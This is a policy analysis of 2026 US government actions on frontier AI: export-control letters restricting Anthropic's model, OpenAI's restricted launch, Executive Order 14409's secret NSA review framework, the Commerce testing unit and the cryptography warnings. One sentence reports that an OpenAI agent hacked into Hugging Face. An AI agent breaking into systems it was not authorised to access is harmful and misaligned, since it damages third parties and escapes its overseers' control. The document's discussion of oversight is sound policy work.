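Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, *Title 50 § 4817* of the U.S. Code, concerns emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The president must run a regular process in which several departments identify these technologies, weigh how controls would affect American developers, and give the public notice and a chance to comment. Commerce then controls the identified technologies, and may at first do so just by telling a person that a licence is required.

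So Commerce may act by letter, but only after other departments have reviewed the technology and the public has commented. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler told the House in July that Commerce's letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Commerce had rarely used the process, though nobody outside the department had stopped it from doing so. In a report summarized in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*, a congressional advisory commission criticized the department for asking the public for ideas in 2019 and 2020 and then going no further.

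Lutnick's other provision is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the bureau require a licence by letter, without any prior process, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of named countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea but not Canada or Britain. Officials review applications under this provision with a presumption of denial, so a Toronto hospital that applied to use Fable 5 would have faced a standard meant for those services.

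Commerce could answer that a Chinese agent might use the model from Toronto, and that Anthropic couldn't tell the two users apart. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities give the concern some factual basis, but calls a requirement covering every foreigner unprecedented. Neither provision clearly supports the letter on its own. The emerging technology provision could apply worldwide, but it requires a consultation that Commerce skipped. The military intelligence provision requires no consultation, but it covers only certain countries' services.

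### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Even if Commerce can control a model, it can require a licence only for an export or a similar transfer. Exports include sending technology abroad and "deemed exports", which are releases of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Under the law, an engineer in California who gives a controlled design to a Brazilian colleague has exported it to Brazil.

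Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic controls. Users send it text and get text back, but never receive the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The bureau has long said that this kind of remote use isn't an export. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that the bureau still publishes, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a 2016 rule under which potential access to technology isn't a release unless it reveals the technology. The deemed-export rule also doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

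Commerce has two possible replies. One is to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this to its models. Harvard Law Review argues that the rules on object code undermine this reply, because the bureau doesn't count the chance of laborious copying as a release of object code.

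The other reply is that some of the model's answers might be controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for a foreign user, that answer might be covered, and the user would certainly have received it. Rozenshtein thought this argument gave the government at least a plausible case. But he wrote before the letter became public, and Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole rather than particular kinds of answer. To defend a total ban on these grounds, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

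In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Members may have wanted only to remove a doubt, but they probably would not have needed the bill if Commerce clearly had this power.

Anthropic or a customer could also have raised exceptions for information. The export regulations exempt software that a company has distributed widely, but that argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that users never receive the model, so a lawyer would have to offer the two as alternatives. The emergency powers act also protects "informational materials," which helped TikTok in 2020. Harvard Law Review treats this protection as a limit on emergency powers that the export regulations lack. However, the emerging-technology provision that Lutnick cited bars Commerce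 from controlling anything the protection covers. Whether a chatbot's answers count as informational materials is unsettled, but the question would have arisen under that provision.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Sixteen months earlier, Commerce had a public rule for the most advanced models. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It required licences for exports of advanced chips and created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of the most capable models, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The GAO found that the rule took effect on January 13, but companies didn't have to comply until May 15.

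Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Kessler told his staff not to enforce the rule. The bureau promised to formalize the rescission by regulation and issue a replacement later. Lawyers still disagree about whether to call the rule rescinded or merely unenforced, and the law firm Pillsbury advises that companies are left to judge the risk themselves.

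Commerce had no working category for model weights when it became worried about Fable 5. With one, it could have required licences, under published terms, for sending the weights abroad or showing them to foreign staff. Dropping the rule therefore helps explain why Lutnick turned to unusual provisions. But keeping it wouldn't have given him a clear right to cut off the public, because ordinary users never receive the weights.

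### The lawsuit

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion asked the judge to strike down the order and said it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026), and that the model's output was protected information.

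Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later. Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The restrictions ended after 18 days, before a court could decide whether using a hosted model is an export, so Commerce can make the same argument next time. President Trump's emergency tariffs, by contrast, lasted long enough for the Supreme Court to strike them down.

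Anthropic, which had the most to lose, chose to negotiate. It was willing to sue the government and was already fighting the Pentagon in court, but its models were offline, and a deal could restore them faster than a lawsuit.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month. In late June, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to limit the launch to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

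OpenAI agreed, and on June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, it gave GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each one, but OpenAI said only that it had shared their names. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI also said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. On July 8 the administration cleared the model for wide release.

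### Licensing in all but name

The two cases started an argument about whether the United States now licenses AI models. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, which set up voluntary early access for the government and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration still describes the arrangement as voluntary.

When the president signed the order, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, predicted that it would become an involuntary licensing system. On June 26, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he said events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission.

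The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reached the same conclusion from the other side of politics. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step creates a licensing system, but that together the steps let the president decide who gets a model early and when a company may release it. Conner worries that an administration could secretly give its allies early access or hold back a favoured company's competitor. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

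Bailey, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, is less concerned with the word "licensing". He calls the episode "vibe policymaking" and blames missing institutions. The government, he says, has no reliable way to measure the risk of a new model, no agreed process for acting on it and too few technical experts. He wants a fixed scale that ties each level of danger to a known response. On his account, a licensing system with published standards would be an improvement.

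Whether "licensing" is the right word depends on the case. Anthropic faced a legal requirement with criminal penalties, and Lutnick used the word "license". OpenAI received a request that it could lawfully have refused, but the request came 13 days after the government had shut down its competitor's models. In July, Ami Bera, a Democratic member of the House, asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's voluntary route. His reply is the best evidence that the arrangement is partly compulsory, because he holds that power and described it as a reason to cooperate.

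This arrangement still lacks most of what makes a licensing system useful to the companies under it. A drug company knows what evidence the FDA wants, gets a decision with reasons and can appeal, while AI companies in June 2026 had no published standard and no appeal. But OpenAI waited only 12 days for its wide release, much less time than most licensing systems would take.

### Did blocked lawmaking cause it?

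The government acted within three days of Fable 5's release, while CISA's rule on reporting cyber incidents has taken more than four and a half years. So the federal government can still stop a technology quickly, at least when one American company runs it on its own computers. Commerce could not do the same with Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic says found the same flaws.

The government needs much less capacity to stop a model than to judge its risks. Officials had helped to test Fable 5 and had reportedly approved it, then reversed themselves after a report from another company. If Bailey is right about the shortage of experts, weak state capacity may have made the action broader than it needed to be, because officials who can't tell within a few days whether a jailbreak is serious may feel safer shutting everything down.

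The evasion hypothesis explains less. It applies only if the president wanted a law, or expected to need one, and could not get it through Congress. The best evidence for it is the Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House but not become law when Commerce acted as if it already had the power the bill would grant. But the bill would have made Lutnick's letter easier to defend in court, so passing it would probably have led to more such letters. The hypothesis predicts instead that presidents act alone less when Congress can legislate.

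The administration does not seem to have wanted a licensing law either. Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement. The administration had also stopped enforcing the one public rule that covered model weights, without pressure from a court or a vote in Congress.

Procedural requirements don't explain the choice of a private letter either, because Congress had exempted export controls from ordinary rulemaking. Commerce could have issued a public rule that took effect at once, as the Biden administration did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could also use a holding category in the export regulations to publish a technical threshold for all developers. Either route would have taken longer than a letter, since officials would have had to decide which features of a model mattered. But they needed to make that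 decision anyway to treat companies alike, and no outsider could have vetoed it.

By July 2026 Commerce hadn't added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, although it had full legal authority to do so. It was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The same agency, with the same powers and staff, had issued the June order quickly, which suggests that its leaders' priorities mattered more than any obstacle.

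The letter had advantages over a rule because it was fast and private, it applied to one company, and Lutnick could trade its withdrawal for promises. A president who has such a tool will often use it whether or not Congress can act, as Moe and Howell's model of unilateral action predicts. An emergency would also justify a quick order in a country without veto points, because a legislature cannot write a good law in three days.

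Officials' later actions are more telling than those of the first week, when they may have had no time for anything else. In July members of both parties asked Kessler about relying on private letters and reactive enforcement instead of clear rules. He said he expected more rules on model releases in time, pointed to the voluntary framework, and told a Republican who questioned the bureau's priorities that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". He did not blame Congress for failing to provide a better law.

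## Documents and reporting on how agencies share oversight of frontier AI

The voluntary framework that Kessler pointed to comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order spreads work on the most capable AI models across about 15 federal offices, so it directly tests the claim that agencies handle shared problems badly. The order is public, but much of what agencies have done under it is secret, and reporters have learned about it mainly from anonymous sources.

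### What the order assigns

Trump had planned to sign a similar draft on May 21. He pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives most tasks a deadline of 30 or 60 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calculates the dates.

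| Due | Task | Who leads | Whom they must consult or work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2 | Give priority to defending national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | Nobody named |
| July 2 | Do the same for the Defense Department's own systems | Defense Department | Nobody named |
| July 2 | Issue binding directives to civilian agencies; help states, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get defensive tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | Budget office, national security adviser, national cyber director |
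| July 2 | Form a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury | National cyber director, National Security Agency, CISA |
| July 2 | Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | Budget office | National cyber director, CISA |
| August 1 | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Personnel office | Nobody named |
| August 1 | Build a classified benchmark and design the voluntary framework | Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA together | National cyber director, the president's science adviser, and Commerce through NIST |
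| No date | Give priority to prosecuting AI-assisted hacking | Justice Department | Nobody named |

The benchmark is a secret set of tests that measure how good a model is at hacking. The same group sets the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The final decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The wording could mean that the director has the final say only on the threshold, but Crowell & Moring reads it as letting the director decide which models are covered.

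Before deciding, the director must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other Defense officials. Commerce isn't on that list, although its testing unit had more experience examining unreleased models than any other civilian office. Commerce helps build the benchmark, but only through the head of NIST, the standards agency that houses the unit. An earlier draft didn't have that restriction, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

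The benchmark also measures only hacking, so the ability to help a buyer of a desktop DNA printer design a dangerous virus wouldn't make a model count as covered.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, and can give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under agreed protections for secrecy and intellectual property. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can repair their systems. The 30 days run before the release to these partners, and the order does not limit how long they may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

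The order then rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the order cites no statute that would allow licensing, so the clause gave up little power. Companies can decline to hand over their models, but Breaking Defense (2026) notes that they can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. President Biden's 2023 order was almost the reverse, with compulsory reporting but no request for the models themselves.

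Under a standard clause at the end of the order, nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has no claim under it. Another standard clause requires agencies to do the work with money they already have. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury hadn't specifically asked for any 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

The order follows GAO's advice on shared tasks well in setting dates and naming participants, but poorly on funding and leadership. Three departments share the lead on frontier models, and the order doesn't specify who settles disagreements among them.

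### A framework few people have read

The agencies worked quickly. The White House announced the clearinghouse, which it calls GOLD EAGLE, on July 14, twelve days late. A White House official said the framework was finished by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). By contrast, the budget office's guidance to regulators under Trump's first AI order came out about 16 months late.

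The framework was easier to produce than that guidance in one respect, since it is not binding and nobody outside the government had to agree to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, but no public comment period followed.

The White House then decided not to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so most observers had expected it to be published. The official told Axios that if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On August 4 officials went through the text with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the companies have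 essentially been relying on memory since.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people at those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that a covered model must be closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights private, and must have state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. The text doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During a review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials from several agencies, rather than a single office, would take part. The officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release instead of early ones, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

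One person summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies, in effect, "you know what I mean". That may work for three or four large developers who talk to officials every week, but it is little help to a smaller company trying to work out whether the rules apply to it.

Excluding open models leaves a larger gap. Anyone can download an open model, so the government can't withdraw it after release, and a review beforehand would be the only chance to catch a problem. According to Axios, the framework explicitly doesn't restrict open models once they are released. Even if it had covered open models, it would not have reached Chinese developers, such as the maker of Kimi K2.7.

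Over the summer, an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The break-in exposed another gap in oversight, since the framework has no process for companies to publicly report harm that a model causes before its release, and Congress hasn't passed a law requiring such reports.

### The critics' questions

Few critics object to reviewing models before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts such reviews as reasonable because governments have long checked technologies with both civilian and military uses. She asks what makes a model subject to review, how long a review can last, who chooses the trusted partners, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. She wants developers to be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless the government names a legal power to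 stop the release.

Her best argument comes from the history of encryption. For decades, export rules stated the key length above which an encryption product needed a licence, while the government kept its methods for assessing products secret. Companies could therefore work out their obligations without learning how the government tested products. Officials could reply that a published threshold tempts developers to train a model to score just below it. That is a reason to change thresholds often, and perhaps to keep the test questions secret, but it hardly explains why the length of a review or the way to appeal has to be secret.

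The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody with technical expertise outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes that independent research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the models first. This would add a step to a process that has very few, and Bagley warns that such safeguards can pile up. But the federation acknowledges that the step would take time, and a second opinion might have been useful before officials reversed themselves on Fable 5.

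Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and that smaller and open-source labs fear customers will prefer models the government has approved. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the text published. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" on X (Fortune, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill that would move the oversight to a civilian framework.

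In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, filed four requests under the Freedom of Information Act for the text, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. It sued on September 1, about three weeks later, because no agency had produced a record. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) reports that the national cyber director's office had said it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Bagley counts open-records law among the procedures that burden agencies. Here it was outsiders' main legal means of seeing rules that already affected which products reached the market, but it was slow. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found the text still unpublished in mid-October.

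The same filing describes one veto point. GOLD EAGLE needs companies to share details of software flaws, and a 2015 law protects them from lawsuits when they do. Those protections were due to expire on September 30. An unnamed senior official had said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension. When Protect Democracy sued, the House had included an extension in its defence bill and the Senate had included one in a stopgap spending bill, but neither had become law. An executive order cannot replace those protections, because only Congress can change who may sue whom.

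### The testing unit at Commerce

The agency that might have led this work is small and has had an unsettled few years. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Commerce created it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

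The institute's work changed less than its names. It had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the institute announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the first two. Five of the largest American developers had therefore agreed to let Commerce test their models a month before the order. That same week, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House's cyber office was drafting a separate plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Two parts of the executive branch were building similar programmes at once, the kind of overlap GAO has reported since 2011.

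NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the unit's job as leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The NSA could sensibly handle the classified tests of hacking and leave the rest to Commerce. But the order doesn't divide the work this way, and both agencies would still test for cyberattack risks.

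The unit has few resources for either role. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki and so a weak source, puts the unit's first budget at $10 million in 2024, about a twelfth of what Commerce's export control bureau had for enforcement in 2026. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), calls the unit "tiny." The order gave it no money. Anthropic's promise of staff and computing power helps with the shortage but makes the unit depend on a company it tests.

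In June, officials told the unit to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause doesn't seem to have been total, since the unit's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. Officials may have let the unit keep publishing on Chinese models, which would fit the administration's wish to beat China, or the pause may have taken effect gradually. By November, the Associated Press found that the unit had stopped publishing its research.

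Its leadership also kept changing. In April the administration dropped a plan to appoint a former Anthropic researcher and chose Chris Fall instead. He resigned in July. Commerce said his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that it expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become NIST director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. In November the unit still had no permanent leader. Neither Congress nor a pending rule appears to have held up the appointment, so the vacancy looks like a failure of management or a lack of interest.

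### Who is in charge

In June several cabinet officials influenced AI policy, and their influence didn't match their formal duties. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon raised its concerns about Fable 5 with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing. A person familiar with the administration's thinking described Bessent as more reasonable than Defense Secretary Hegseth. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

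These divisions didn't slow the government down in June, but they probably made it less consistent, since Commerce sent Anthropic a legal order while two White House offices only made a request to OpenAI.

In early October, a week after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists its other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. In 2025 Trump had put Ferguson in charge of the Federal Trade Commission, Michael in charge of research and engineering at the Pentagon, and Kupor in charge of the personnel office. None of those posts is at Commerce. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance and Bessent are also members.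 Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

The White House AI task force's main job is to carry out an Accord on Super Intelligence with six AI developers. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Clayton knows the model because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a body of that kind for stockbrokers. Statutes give the commission power over the brokers' body, but Stan notes that the task force has no statutory authority, so a developer that disliked the standards could leave.

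The obvious comparison is John Koskinen's council on the Year 2000 bug, which also had no power to overrule a department. Clayton has one advantage, because his regular job gives him some authority over the NSA, which belongs to both the intelligence community and the Defense Department. But he also has to run the intelligence community, whereas Koskinen worked only on the Year 2000 bug for two years. Koskinen's departments wanted the same result, while these officials had spent the summer disagreeing about how much to restrict AI companies.

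The lines of command became harder to follow within days of Clayton's appointment. The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to a report by the news site The Information, relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In April, Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the unit. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the unit's staff to report to it informally. PBS News also carried the story in *AP sources* (2026).

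The report raised concerns about the testers' independence, because a technical finding is less credible if it passes through political officials before release. But the arrangement also has an advantage. The order requires the NSA director to consult Kratsios and Cairncross but not Commerce, so moving the testers closer to those two officials gives the test findings a route into the decision that the order did not provide. An amended order could have created the same route publicly, and would have made clear to staff whom they reported to.

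### What secrecy and unnamed sources leave open

The evidence about these arrangements varies widely in quality. The order, the unit's own page and Commerce's statement about Fall's resignation are on the record. Protect Democracy's filing is a public document, though its lawyers wrote it to win a case. Reports of the framework's contents, the pause in publishing, the quarrels among cabinet officials and the staff moves all come from unnamed people.

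Some of those accounts support each other. Two news organizations reported that CAISI staff were coming under the White House. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that the unit would stop publishing, and the Associated Press found in November that it had. The leaked contents of the framework are weaker evidence, because the people describing it were relying on memory and may have wanted journalists to press for changes. Officials competing for control of a policy also have reasons to make each other look bad, so the reports could exaggerate the divisions. They could also miss some, since satisfied officials have little reason to contact reporters.

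More important facts haven't leaked, including whether the NSA has designated any model as covered, whether a review has ever run past 30 days, and whether testers have found a danger that a company then fixed. De Mooy asks for annual figures on these points. Without them, people outside the government can tell that the agencies agreed on a document in 60 days, but not whether their joint reviews work. Members of Congress could ask GAO to look at the unpublished records.

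### The cryptography warnings

The events of late November and early December 2026 are a rare public example of these agencies responding to the same problem. Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers with no prior contact set up a secret key. It is secure only while certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. Large quantum computers could solve some of those problems, so NIST has issued newer standards based on different ones, which involve grids of points called lattices. Governments and companies are slowly switching to the new standards.

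On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results from an unreleased Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a new quantum attack on problems with a particular structure, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of specialists, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break NIST's standards. The group expects the attack to improve but still advised everyone to continue switching to those standards.

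On December 2 the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. The next day NIST said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the lattice results and remained confident in its standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, then explained that the NSA's advice came from a separate discovery about cryptography now in use. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), the British agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

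On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and moved up their own switch to newer cryptographic standards, to the first half of 2027.

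The coordination was good on the substance. The companies gave the government time to prepare, and each agency spoke about what it knew best, the NSA about sensitive networks and NIST about its own standards. An ally got a briefing early enough to check the claim and say so publicly. Everyone gave users the same advice, to move to the newer standards. NIST could issue a public technical judgement within days, while its AI testing unit had stopped publishing.

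The timing was worse, because for a few days the public knew that Anthropic had found a new attack on lattice problems and that the NSA wanted sensitive networks to move quickly to standards built on lattices, but didn't know about the second discovery that explained the hurry. A hospital's security manager could reasonably have concluded that the new standards were at risk. The Financial Times later reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but the price of Bitcoin fell sharply anyway, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026). A joint statement on December 2 could have avoided some of this without naming any algorithm.

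The episode is limited evidence about the effect of Executive Order 14409, because outsiders can't tell whether the companies reported through the framework or the clearinghouse. If they did, it would be the best result those arrangements have produced so far, but if they telephoned the NSA, they could have done the same without the order. The task was also easier than reviewing a model. NIST and the NSA already had settled roles in cryptography, nobody had to decide whether a company could sell a product, and both companies had good reason to want the flaws handled quietly. A less willing developer, or one in another country, might have told nobody.

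Replacing the old cryptography will be harder to coordinate than the warnings were. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but no single agency can require every hospital, utility and software supplier to switch. The order's plan to help the smallest of them includes no new money.

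## Before and after the federal cuts of 2025

CISA had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and about 2,400 a year later, so if it orders civilian agencies to replace their cryptography, it will do so with a much smaller staff. Most of the government shrank too. Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management, said in November 2025 that about 317,000 people had left federal jobs that year and about 68,000 had joined.

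In the same period the administration removed or skipped many procedures, which makes 2025 and 2026 a rough test of the execution claim. If procedure was the main cause of delay, agencies should have sped up. If agencies were slow because they lacked skilled people, a net loss of a quarter of a million employees should have slowed them further. But the two changes often affected the same offices at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

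### Repealing rules without comment

In February 2025 President Trump told agencies to look for regulations that might be unlawful. In April he told them to repeal the most clearly unlawful ones without notice and comment, using the good-cause exemption. The White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* lists ten Supreme Court decisions for agencies to check their rules against, starting with *Loper Bright*. Trump argued that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when the law requires repeal anyway.

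The weak point is who decides that a rule is unlawful. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, accept that an agency may skip comments when a court or Congress has already struck a rule down. An agency that has merely changed its mind about a statute usually still has choices that comments can inform, such as repealing only part of the rule. *Loper Bright* also left in place the earlier decisions upholding particular rules. Some opponents of regulation had doubts as well. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules* calls the exemption "an alluring shortcut" for the rarest cases.

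Few agencies used the new theory. In *The deregulation machine hits bureaucratic resistance*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favoured the effort, blamed the bureaucracy. Agency lawyers may also have expected to lose in court. Someone who understands a rule also has to write its repeal, which is harder after staff have left.

Agencies did skip notice and comment for other reasons. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that about 31 percent of final rules from January 20 to July 31, 2025 were issued without it. That is below the shares that GAO found for 2003 to 2010. The two counts may define things differently, but together they give no sign that agencies skipped the process unusually often. Their reasons for skipping it changed more than how often they did so.

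In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency used the exemption to give oil and gas companies more time to meet limits on methane. Environmental groups sued. In December the agency issued a final version of the rule, and the court dismissed the case against the July version as moot. The companies got the extra time immediately, and no judge decided whether the agency was entitled to skip public comment.

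Courts rejected some other shortcuts. In February 2026 the Justice Department changed how immigrants can appeal removal orders, calling the change a matter of internal procedure. A federal judge threw out the main parts because they affected people outside the government, and the department appealed. In December 2025 another judge rejected a halt on federal approvals for wind energy. The agencies had justified it by citing the president's instruction, which she held wasn't reason enough. But nobody sued when the Energy Department repealed a limit on water flow from shower heads within a week of a presidential order, perhaps because almost every shower head on sale already met the old limit.

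Each of these actions removed or postponed a duty, or stopped something. They confirm that notice and comment slows agencies down. They are poor evidence that agencies can now do more, because delaying a methane rule takes far fewer people than measuring methane.

### Environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions, including permits for private projects, but not to choose the least harmful option. The longest kind of study is an environmental impact statement. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) wrote the rules that all agencies followed for these studies.

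CEQ withdrew all of those rules on February 25, 2025, effective 45 days later. It took comments only after announcing the withdrawal, and published its final decision in the Federal Register (2026) on January 8. The statute still applies, and according to Pillsbury, agencies are revising their own procedures to replace the common ones. A developer who needs approval from three agencies may therefore have to follow three sets of procedures.

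The administration regards the change as a success. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in the Interior Department's *Trump Administration Delivers Historic NEPA Reform, Unleashing Resources on America's Public Lands* that opponents had "twisted" the law "into a weapon" against energy projects. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) reports that agencies have adopted 195 categorical exclusions, classes of action that normally need no detailed study, and that Interior's emergency procedures can produce a permit in under 28 days.

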